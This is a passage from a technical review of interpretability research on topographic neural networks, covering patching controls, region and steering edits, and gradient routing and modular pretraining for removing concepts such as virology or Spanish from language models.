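"Sufficient" overstates this result. In a separate measurement on one class, patching the chosen units at α = 1 moved the logit by 0.9 to 1.3, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random units. Raising a class's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other class by about 2.7, which often won't change the model's answer. The study also uses the absolute size of the change, so a patch that lowered the class's score would count as much as one that raised it.

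The effect was weaker in the four-layer TinyViT, where the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1. The penalised weights had grown much more than in ViT-S, so Ranka and colleagues also tried α = 0.38, which should have matched the larger model's effective penalty, and got a ratio of 1.11. They suggest that four layers may be too few for such groups to form, but caution that the two models also differ in width, accuracy and length of training, and that TinyViT had only one seed per setting.

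### The comparison with random units

The ratio was already 1.68 in models trained without a penalty, where a unit's position has no meaning. Part of the effect must therefore come from how Ranka and colleagues chose the units. Patching units with large activations usually has a larger effect, whatever those units respond to. A unit that is strongly active on every image could be among the top 16 for all 20 classes.

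*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes a similar objection to an earlier study of language models, which used a localiser to pick out "language network" units, set them to zero and found that performance dropped. The paper argues that the localiser may simply have found outliers, units with activations so extreme that removing them would damage performance on almost any task. Patching is gentler than zeroing because it inserts activations from a real image, but choosing the most active units still favours outliers. A better control would be randomly chosen units with equally large activations.

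In ordinary language models, ablating selected units also has a larger effect than ablating random ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammatical agreement reduced performance on BLiMP by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units, the reductions were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the ratio fell from about 5.5 to 1.2. Ranka and colleagues report results only for sets of 16 units out of 384, about 4%, so it isn't clear how much their ratios depend on set size.

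A region for a concept should also matter more for that concept than for others. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested this by removing clusters of neurons from image networks and checking whether the damage fell on some classes more than others, again compared with random groups. Ranka and colleagues don't report what their patches did to the other classes, so a group that disturbs many predictions at once could still get a high ratio.

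The statistical evidence for the penalty's effect is weaker than reported. Ranka and colleagues give p < 0.0001 for the difference between α = 1 and no penalty, but they treat the 60 combinations of class and seed as separate observations. The penalty acts on a whole model, and there were only three models at each strength. A test on the three seeds gives p = 0.082, which misses the usual 5% threshold. They correctly note that three seeds are too few for such a test to detect much. The test also appears to use the single-class measurement, where the ratios varied widely (3.77, 2.36 and 2.22). Over all 20 classes, the three seeds gave 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all well above the unpenalised average. The penalty probably did raise the ratio in ViT-S.

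### How close together the units were

Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units a topographic cluster, but they chose them by activation alone, without requiring them to be adjacent. When they checked the spacing afterwards, the mean distance between two of the 16 at α = 1 was 9.95 steps on the sheet, compared with an average of 10.62 for random sets.

The mean distance between units in a solid 4-by-4 block is about 2.1. The chosen units' mean distance was only 8% of the way from the value for a random scatter to the value for a compact block. The difference from the unpenalised model is statistically significant, with the same caveat about counting 60 observations, but the units don't form a visible patch on the sheet. In the terminology of functional localisers, these 16 units are a list of active units rather than a region.

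The weak penalty makes the role of position even more doubtful. At α = 0.1, the patching ratio had already made just over half of its total rise, but the mean distance had fallen by only 0.7%, which is well within chance. Closer spacing of the chosen units therefore doesn't explain the rise at that setting. The penalty may have changed how the units interact without gathering the most active ones in one place.

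A direct test would patch a compact block of units and compare the effect with that of patching an equally selective set scattered over the same sheet. If the block had no more effect than the scattered set, position would add nothing beyond selectivity. As another control, Ranka and colleagues propose that future work sort an ordinary model's units after training and repeat the measurements.

### Driving and suppressing face units in Topo-Omni

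In the other study of particular categories, AlKhamissi and colleagues steered units in the vision encoder of Topo-Omni. The steering direction for each category was the units' average activations on that category minus their average activations on all the others. To drive a region, they added a multiple of this direction to the chosen units' activations, and to suppress it, they subtracted one.

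Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus, whatever it showed. Driving the same share of units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had much weaker effects. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units, the model could identify hardly any faces, though it still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the regions for those other categories only slightly reduced face identification.

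These results are stronger evidence than a change in a logit because they concern the model's answers. They also show that the effect is specific, since suppressing the object region, a disturbance of similar size, did not ruin face identification.

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. Suppression is weak evidence of necessity, however, because subtracting the face signal can do more than remove it. On an image without a face, it can push the units below their normal level, which may act on later layers as strong evidence against a face. Replacing the units' activations with their average would be a fairer test of whether the model can recognise faces without them.

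The experiment also does not show that the layout made any difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no intervention on random units or on the control model fine-tuned without the spatial loss. The control's selective units differed mainly in being scattered, so the same intervention might work on them too. The experiment is good evidence that a localiser can find units that drive an answer, but showing that those units need to be neighbours would require repeating the intervention on the control model.

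### No comparable test on a language model

Nobody appears to have repeated any of these experiments on text in a language model with a spatial layout. Ranka and colleagues list it as future work, and Deb and colleagues didn't test whether changing a region of their GPTs changes what the models write.

Studies of ordinary language models suggest that the results would depend heavily on the method. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for language-selective units in 17 models. It estimated how much the output depends on each unit by multiplying the unit's activation by its gradient, then ablated the top-scoring units. Ablating the Chinese-selective units increased the loss on Chinese sentences more than on English ones in all 17 models. Ablating the English-selective units clearly harmed English more than Chinese in only five.

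Changing how units were scored changed which language the study could localise, and how cleanly. The only conclusion that held across scoring methods was that some language-specific structure can be localised in most models. A map of t-values is another scoring method, so a "French region" found with it may differ from one found with gradients.

Scoring by estimated effect can also produce very large ratios. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes steering an ordinary model with 100 neurons chosen partly by gradient. These neurons moved a logit by 11.06, while random neurons moved it by 0.05, a ratio of 221. The chosen neurons had no spatial layout, and the selection already took their likely effect into account. The ratio of 2.79 in ViT-S is therefore informative only when compared with the 1.68 that the same procedure gave without the penalty.

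### Whether the penalty reduced superposition

Ranka and colleagues also tested whether smoothing makes single units easier to interpret. Their monosemanticity score measures how unevenly a unit's activation is spread over the 100 classes:

M_u = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the unit's activation over the classes, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. A unit that responds equally to all 100 classes scores 0, one that responds equally to ten scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 at α = 1, a difference well within chance. A unit that responds equally to 34 classes would score about the same. Ranka and colleagues point out that classes may be too coarse a measure, since a unit could respond to one texture that many classes share.

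They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a list of features, on the sixth layer's outputs. The average number of active features per token fell by 11% at α = 1. The share of features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. They interpret both changes as signs of reduced superposition.

The reported counts of active features are all above 1,000, which doesn't match the SAE the study describes. That SAE keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so no more than 32 can be active. An appendix describes a different SAE, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features. Its counts are similar, so the main results probably come from an SAE of that kind too.

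Even then, the SAEs can't have separated the features well. They used more than half of their 2,048 features on an average token to describe only 384 numbers. The features of the SAE in the appendix had monosemanticity scores of 0.02 to 0.03, so by this measure they were much less selective than the units they were supposed to disentangle.

A further complication is that the strongly penalised models were also the least accurate. Across all nine models, accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. Ranka and colleagues give two reasons to think that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. First, at α = 0.1 the number of features rose slightly while the number of directions fell, so the two must measure different things. This point is about dimensionality and doesn't address accuracy. Second, two of the three models at α = 1 had 54 and 37 fewer active features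 than their accuracy predicted, though the third had 21 more. On average, that leaves about 23 features unexplained out of a total fall of 140. Ranka and colleagues call the result only suggestive and say that comparing models of equal accuracy would settle the matter.

A simpler explanation may be that the SAE needed fewer features because the activations varied in fewer directions. At α = 1, 95% of the variation in activations fitted into 142 directions instead of 167, consistent with Deb and colleagues' finding that smoothing reduces dimensionality. The number of active features per direction rose slightly, from 7.6 to 8.0. With SAEs this poor, the rise means little, but it doesn't support the idea that the features overlap less.

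### How a group can matter while its units stay polysemantic

A group of units can gain influence without any of its units becoming more selective. Suppose four units each have an activation of 1 on cats and on one other class (cars, boats, trees or cups), and 0 otherwise.

In model A, the later layers convert the four activations into changes of +1, +1, −1 and 0 in the cat logit, so patching all four from a cat image into a dog image raises the cat logit by 1. In model B, each unit contributes +1, so the same patch raises it by 4. Despite this difference in the group's influence, the monosemanticity scores are the same in both models because each unit responds equally to two classes.

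Ranka and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Their monosemanticity score describes one unit at a time, whereas patching measures what several units do together. They argue that smoothing organises units into groups that act jointly, a kind of improvement that current single-unit scores miss.

The explanation is plausible, and weak coordination would be enough to produce the reported effect. If 16 units have equally large and uncorrelated effects, their total is typically four times the effect of one unit. With an average correlation of 0.12 between the effects, it is about 6.7 times. If the random sets stay uncorrelated, this two-thirds increase matches the rise in the patching ratio. But Ranka and colleagues didn't measure these correlations, and the small change in distance is weak evidence that the coordinated units were neighbours.

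Some superposition remains in the four-unit example. In model B, a car activates one of the four units, which interferes by adding 1 to the cat logit. Setting all four units to zero removes the cat signal, but it also removes one unit's response to each of the other four classes. The sum of the four activations is a much cleaner signal for cats than any single unit, since it is 4 for a cat and 1 for a car. But that sum is a direction in activation space, and a probe could find it just as well if the units were scattered.

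Spatial order and superposition are separate properties. Reordering a finished model's units changes which units are neighbours but not how features overlap. Smoothing during training does change the features, but it leaves fewer dimensions to hold them, so the model must pack them more tightly or drop some. Dropping features could partly explain the lower accuracy at α = 1.

Overlap between concepts might still cause less trouble if the layout places related concepts together. In Topo-Omni, the body region responds to faces about as strongly as to bodies, so a careless change there would be more likely to affect faces than something unrelated, and that mistake is easier to predict and test for.

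## Changing behaviour by editing a region

Editing a region means altering the activations or weights of the units in one patch of the sheet. Each unit u adds its activation a_u times its write weights w_u to the residual stream, so a patch P of c_fc units adds

Σ_{u in P} a_u w_u

Silencing the patch removes exactly this part of the layer's output. The formula doesn't cover how later layers react to the change.

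Because TopoLoss smooths only the read weights, units in a small patch tend to have nearly equal activations but can have different write weights. If the activations all equal a, the patch adds a Σ w_u, where w_u is the vector of unit u's write weights. The patch then acts as one large unit with write weights Σ w_u, which may be large or close to zero.

### Write weights that add up or cancel

Suppose a patch has three units, each with an activation of 2 on medical text. In model A, their write weights are (1, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1) and (1.1, −0.1), which sum to (3, 0), so the patch adds (6, 0) to the residual stream. Silencing all three units removes the whole contribution, and silencing one removes about a third of it.

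In model B, the write weights are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.9) and (−0.5, −0.8), which sum to (0, 0.1). The patch adds only (0, 0.2), so silencing all of it changes almost nothing. Silencing the first unit alone removes (2, 0), a change ten times as large, because silencing the other two units no longer offsets it. The two models would have identical selectivity maps.

A patch like B's can still matter if its units' activations differ slightly. With activations of 2.2, 2 and 1.8, it adds (0.3, 0.36), more than twice as much as before. The same differences barely change what model A's patch adds, which is (5.98, 0.06).

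The way weights are trained gives some reason to expect real patches to be more like A's. On each token, the gradient for a unit's write weights is the unit's activation times a vector shared by every unit in the layer. Two units that always fire equally therefore receive equal updates. If their write weights start at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) and both move by (1, 1), they end at (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1), which point in nearly the same direction. But neighbours in a TopoNet are only roughly alike, and using the differences between them may lower the next-token loss.

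A researcher can check this from the weights alone by dividing the length of the sum of the write vectors by the sum of their lengths. The ratio is 0.99 for model A and 0.03 for model B. It would be about 0.2 for 25 units with unrelated write vectors of equal length. The researcher can also see which words a patch favours by multiplying the summed vector by the model's final matrix, a technique that Zhang and colleagues list as vocabulary projection.

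A designer could also smooth the write weights by placing each hidden unit's outgoing vector at the unit's position on the sheet. Deb and colleagues smoothed the second feed-forward layer of their image transformer, but they laid out that layer's outputs. This orders the numbers added to the residual stream, but not the hidden units' write vectors.

### Ways to edit a patch

The table gives the immediate effect of each edit. Here m_u is a unit's average activation, b_u is its bias, and g is the layer's nonlinear function.

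| Edit | Change in the layer's output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | −Σ a_u w_u | Also removes what the patch adds on ordinary text |
| Replace activations with their mean | Σ (m_u − a_u) w_u | Erases other concepts that the units respond to |
| Multiply activations by s | (s − 1) Σ a_u w_u | Pushes activations outside their normal range |
| Add a constant c to activations | c Σ w_u | Acts on every token, relevant or not |
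| Delete read weights | Σ (g(b_u) − a_u) w_u | Leaves a constant output if the bias isn't zero |
| Delete write weights | −Σ a_u w_u | Same as zeroing, but permanent |

To suppress a concept, a researcher should fix the unit's activation at its mean on text without the concept, rather than at zero. Suppose a unit averages 2 on medical text and 0.3 on other text. Setting it to zero removes an average of 0.3 times its write vector from other text, which the edit was not meant to change. Fixing it at 0.3 keeps its average contribution to other text the same and removes only the extra 1.7 on medical text.

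Whether an ablation sets activations to zero or to their mean may matter more in GPT-2-style models than in newer ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* repeated its ablations with the average activation in place of zero. For Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. For GPT-2, the correlation was only 0.541, because its average activations are often far from zero. With mean replacement, ablating the top 1% of units reduced performance by 7.88%, only slightly more than the 5.82% for random units.

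Multiplying activations strengthens a concept only where the patch already fires. With s = 3, the unit in the example would go from 2 to 6 on medical text and from 0.3 to 0.9 elsewhere. This is useful for amplifying a concept without introducing it everywhere. To make the model bring up medicine in a conversation about sport, the researcher would have to add a constant or fix the activations at a high value.

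Deleting weights changes the model file, so the edit affects anyone who runs the model. Deleting only a unit's read weights can leave it with a constant activation from its bias. With GELU as g, a bias of 0.5 would give an activation of about 0.35. Zhang and colleagues also describe a gentler permanent edit: freezing the rest of the model and retraining only the selected weights on examples of the desired behaviour.

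Any of these edits can put the model in states that never occurred in training, which is why *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats its lesions as a stress test.

### Why editing one unit does little

In a patch of 25 units with equal activations and equal write vectors, silencing one unit removes 4% of the signal. The more strongly training has smoothed a layer, the more neighbouring units still perform the same function after one is silenced.

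Silencing a region can also leave part of the signal in the units just outside its edge. Suppose a researcher silences a 5-by-5 block whose units each have an activation of 2, and the 24 units around it each have an activation of 1. If all the write vectors are equal, the block carries 50/74 of the signal, so about a third survives. Silencing a wider area would remove more of the signal, but also more of what the outer units contribute to other concepts.

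The signal may also reach the output by other routes. Each of GPT-Neo-125M's 12 blocks has its own c_fc sheet, and TopoLoss doesn't align one sheet with the next. A thorough edit might need a separate patch in every block.

Partial edits can also fail differently from complete ones. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off groups of attention heads in ordinary language models until their answers resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Restoring all of a group's heads while the model read the prompt undid 53 of 54 such lesions. For most heads, restoring that head alone ended the aphasia-like speech, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13% were normal. A group of components can thus have an effect that no smaller part of it reproduces, which is a reason to edit whole groups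 and to check the model's output after a partial edit.

### Regions compared with steering vectors

Adding a constant c to a patch's activations adds a fixed vector, c Σ w_u, to the residual stream, where the w_u are the write vectors of the patch's units. A steering vector added at the same point can produce the same effect without special training. It can also point in any direction, not just those the patch's write vectors can combine to form.

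AlKhamissi and colleagues made this kind of edit to Topo-Omni's face units, basing it on contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method. A region could still be the better tool if the restrictions it places on an edit reduce side effects, or if the researcher uses scaling, which makes a change that depends on the input.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for the existing tools. It covers 500 concepts on two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and provides up to 144 labelled examples per concept for finding a direction. Each method then had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent.

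The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which penalises any low grade. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

They also measured detection as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

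| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

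Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer the model well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, and choosing SAE features with labelled texts greatly improved detection without improving steering. Researchers also choose a region by how well its units detect a concept, so a clear patch on a selectivity map is weak evidence that editing that region will steer the model.

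Simple prompting scored highest. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference-of-averages vector stayed at 0.24. Stronger steering made every method based on directions worse at following instructions.

These scores are for adding a concept, but a region edit may be more useful for removing one. Prompting is a poor way to remove a concept from a released model, because whoever controls the prompt can leave the instruction out.

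### Newer results on steering

Steering vectors can work with small side effects when the target is narrow. *TopoSteer* (2026) chooses which layers to steer and, despite its name, does not involve topographic models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the probability score for conscientiousness from 72.5% to 84.7%, while perplexity rose from 26.82 to 26.89. Across six traits, the gains ranged from 7 to 25 percentage points, and perplexity rose by at most 1.3%.

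For comparison, TopoLM's perplexity was 12% higher than its control's before any editing. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but a layout that raises perplexity this much would have to make edits considerably better to be worthwhile. Topo-Omni showed no such loss in performance on its benchmark.

Region edits probably share a weakness of steering in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the possible answers lay on a curve, which formed a loop for days and months.

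If January lies at (1, 0) on a circle and July at (−1, 0), the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any month, while the midpoint of one arc between them is April. Wurgaft and colleagues found that moving along the fitted curve shifted the model's answer through neighbouring values in order. Moving along the straight line made the answer jump between distant values, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

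Multiplying a patch's activations, or adding a constant to them, also moves them in a straight line. Copying in a pattern of activations from real text should be safer than multiplying by a large factor, because the model has already produced that pattern.

For comparison, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing and steering groups of SAE features for countries, translations and changes to verbs. Without the group that handled giving a verb's first letter, the model still ranked single letters highly for "break", including K, E and A. The edit had removed the preference for the first letter but not the ability to extract letters from the word. A region edit could easily look more successful than it was if the only test is whether the expected answer has disappeared.

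### Missing evidence on language

No published study appears to have edited a concept's region in a topographic language model and reported both the effect and the side effects against a control. The pruning test that Deb and colleagues call "lesioning" didn't target a region. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no edits to Topo-Omni's language module, although it has selective units that they could have driven or suppressed.

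Targeted damage can have specific effects even in ordinary language models, which have no spatial layout. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares random and targeted lesions to 2% of a model's components. In its example, random lesions left the answer to "How are you today?" largely coherent, while targeted ones produced very short, repetitive or off-topic replies. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that outperforming edits to random units is too easy a test for a region edit. A region edit should also outperform edits to the best list of units from an ordinary model.

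### A decisive test

The experiment would start with pairs of small GPTs that share their architecture, training text and random seed, one trained with TopoLoss and the other without. Five pairs would be a reasonable minimum, since Ranka and colleagues could conclude little from three seeds. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly a day on one A100, a common data-centre chip, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

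Medicine would be a suitable concept because educational web pages contain plenty of text about it. The researchers would locate its units with one set of texts and test the edits on another, matching the contrasting texts for length and style. If they assigned the concept a region before training, they would not have to search for its units, but they would need the same controls.

They would then edit equal numbers of units in several ways:

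- a compact patch in each layer of the topographic model
- equally selective units scattered over the same sheets
- the most selective units in the ordinary model
- random units with equally large activations, in both models

In GPT-Neo-125M, 1% of the c_fc units is about 369, or 31 per layer, which would fill a square patch between five and six units wide. The second condition may be hard to arrange because smoothing groups selective units together, but the researchers could take some from the edges of several patches. They should also remove the concept from the ordinary model with a steering vector, since that is the method a region edit would have to replace.

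The main measure would be the rise in next-token loss on medical text, supported by differently worded questions that require medical knowledge. The measures of side effects would include the change in perplexity on other subjects, scores on BLiMP, and accuracy on factual questions about neighbouring subjects such as biology and distant ones such as sport. Worse results on biology but not on sport would suggest that the patch covers a broader concept than medicine.

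Edits of the same size can damage a model's general performance by different amounts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a shared core of parameters raised perplexity so much that other losses were hard to interpret. It recommends varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that cause the same overall loss of performance. Here, the researchers could edit from 0.5% to 10% of the units and compare the methods at the edit sizes where each raises the loss on non-medical text by the same amount.

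Suppose three edits each raise the loss on non-medical text by 0.05. In the topographic model, editing either the compact patch or the scattered units raises the medical loss by 1.0, while editing the listed units in the ordinary model raises it by 0.4. Topographic training would then have made the concept easier to remove, but it would not have mattered whether the edited units were neighbours. If the edit to the ordinary model also raised the medical loss by 1.0, the layout would have no advantage for control. To show that position itself helps, editing the compact patch would have to raise the medical loss clearly more than both alternatives.

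## Giving a concept its place during training

If a designer knows beforehand which concept matters, training can put it in a chosen place, so nobody has to search for it later. The methods that do this use a single dimension of the residual stream, a direction in activation space or a block of weights. Unlike a region in a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, this place has no special relation to the units next to it. The designer labels some of the training data in advance, instead of collecting labelled texts after training to find a region.

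### Masking gradients

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, while 0 stops it, so the example can't change the weights behind that point. The mask changes what the model learns from an example but not what it predicts for that example during training.

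For example, suppose a layer writes two numbers to the residual stream, and their gradients on some token are 0.4 and −0.6. Ordinary training would change the weights that produce each number. Multiplying the gradients by the mask (1, 0) gives 0.4 and 0, so only the weights that produce the first number change. If every example of a concept gets this mask, the layer stores what it learns from those examples in the weights that produce the first number. That number then has a fixed meaning, unlike the entries of an ordinary GPT's residual stream.

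Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The inputs were images of handwritten digits, and the code had 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty on large code values. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild images from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced an almost constant image for 0 to 4. This is a demanding test for leakage because the new decoder could have used any remaining trace of the excluded digits.

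### California in entry 0

For a test on language, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the dataset used for TopoLM. Wherever the next token was "California", they set the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to zero for every entry of the residual stream except entry 0. They left the gradients for all other tokens unchanged.

After training, Cloud and colleagues looked for the tokens whose unembedding vectors were most closely aligned with entry 0. A token's unembedding vector is the set of weights that converts the final residual stream into that token's score. "California" came first, followed by two variants of the same word. The next seven were "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los". None of these had been routed, so they conclude that routing a single token had localised a broader concept.

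Adding one number to entry 0 while the trained model runs steers it towards writing about California, as sample completions illustrate. The direction was chosen before training, so there was no need to compute a steering vector from the finished model.

However, five of the ten closest tokens are names of other states, so the entry isn't specific to California. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that increasing entry 0 by some amount raises the score of "California" by 5 and that of "Oregon" by 3. The odds of "California" against "Oregon" then rise by a factor of about 7, but "Oregon" also becomes more likely relative to most other words. Part of the alignment may also have little to do with routing. Names that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar unembedding vectors in any language model, so a large value in entry 0 for "California" would probably come with fairly large values for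 other states.

The alignment also doesn't show that the rest of the residual stream contains no information about California, because the mask applied only where "California" was the next token. In a sentence that begins with "California" and goes on to describe its climate, most tokens would still have trained the whole stream. This may not matter for steering, but it would matter for removing the concept.

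### Deleting a reserved block

Cloud and colleagues reserved feed-forward units, rather than an entry in the residual stream, for the concept they wanted to remove. They added these units to some layers, routed the unwanted material to them during training, and then deleted them. A few steps of fine-tuning on other text afterwards repaired some of the damage.

They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted material was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch without those stories (data filtering) and also tried RMU, which corrupts a finished model's representations of unwanted text.

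When every unwanted story had a label, the filtered model was the most robust to retraining on 64 of those stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did. The filtered model learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, whereas the routed model appears to have stored much of what it learned from them in the reserved units. But routing harmed performance on the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

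The reserved units also seem to capture unlabelled material, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that labelled examples first create useful features in these units. The features then help the model predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error on that text and makes training less likely to produce the same features elsewhere.

They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much next-token loss rose after they deleted these 640 units. The virology texts come from WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge.

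| | Virology text | Virology text without the 20 tokens | General web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after deletion | +1.687 | +1.638 | +1.939 |
| After repair and retraining | +0.182 | +0.171 | +0.032 |

For the second row, the researchers fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two examples. Perplexity on virology text was still about 20% higher than before deletion, compared with 3% on general text. The difference persisted when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those tokens.

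The first row is less encouraging. Immediately after deletion, performance fell more on general text than on virology text, with perplexity rising about sevenfold. The reserved units were evidently important for all kinds of text. Routing had restricted which parts of the model virology tokens could train, but it hadn't kept other text from using the reserved units.

### Keeping other text out of the block

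Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this problem with selective gradient masking. They divide the training data into three groups:

- On text labelled with the concept, only the reserved weights learn.
- On text they are confident is about something else, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the model has to learn to predict it without them.
- On all remaining text, the whole model trains as usual.

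They also mask weight gradients, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked activation gradients. Masking activation gradients stops the learning signal on its way to earlier layers, but can still let labelled examples change some weights outside the block.

The first test used Spanish as the concept. The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. In every block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the rest of the model.

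To do this, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. By the same definition, leakage with data filtering is 100%, because a filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish as it does from any other text.

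These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting part of a model can make some words extremely improbable even if most of the information used to predict them remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other loss measurements by retraining a bias for each word's score, but not when measuring leakage. If deletion inflated the Spanish loss in this way, the figures would understate how much Spanish the model retained.

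The second, more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with weights reserved for biology based on labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. At the same loss on general articles, the masked model was worse at biology than either of two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

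The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain the masked model on 92 million biology tokens before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, but a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Low leakage and slow relearning are much better evidence that a concept was stored separately than a rise in loss immediately after deletion.

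The evidence that absorption is the cause is mixed. In the Spanish experiment, unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing while fine-tuning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

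### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of feed-forward units to every block for each subject. In their main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, but it trained the shared weights only half the time. For a fifth of the general text, they switched on a random module so that the model would work well with or without that module.

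The compute ratio measures how well a model predicts a subject. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic, stories about deadlines, was 0.61. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Even after perfect removal, then, a model would predict these stories fairly well, because it relies mostly on general knowledge of language. Researchers should therefore judge a deletion against a model that never learned the concept, not against complete failure.

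When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM cut the average ratio for deleted subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for data filtering. With complete labels, GRAM had no clear advantage over a simpler method, in which Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four subjects and then added each one with LoRA fine-tuning. Removing LoRA's extra matrices worked about as well as deleting a GRAM module. Reserving a place from the start was more useful when labels were missing or when several subjects had to be switched on together, because combining LoRA additions reduced performance.

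The tests covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run for each method at the two largest sizes. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on a deleted subject, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at it than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it hasn't used GRAM in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

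In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assigned each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles a place in a 1-billion-parameter model. Every layer has 500 shared feed-forward units and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 units from the pool are active when the model processes the article.

On average, two articles share only 1.25 of these units, but each unit belongs to about 75,000 articles. An article's place is therefore a combination of units, and a single unit gives little information about it.

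When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's units and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the first article but kept facts that other articles also contained. The result was close to retraining the model without the first article, whereas two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

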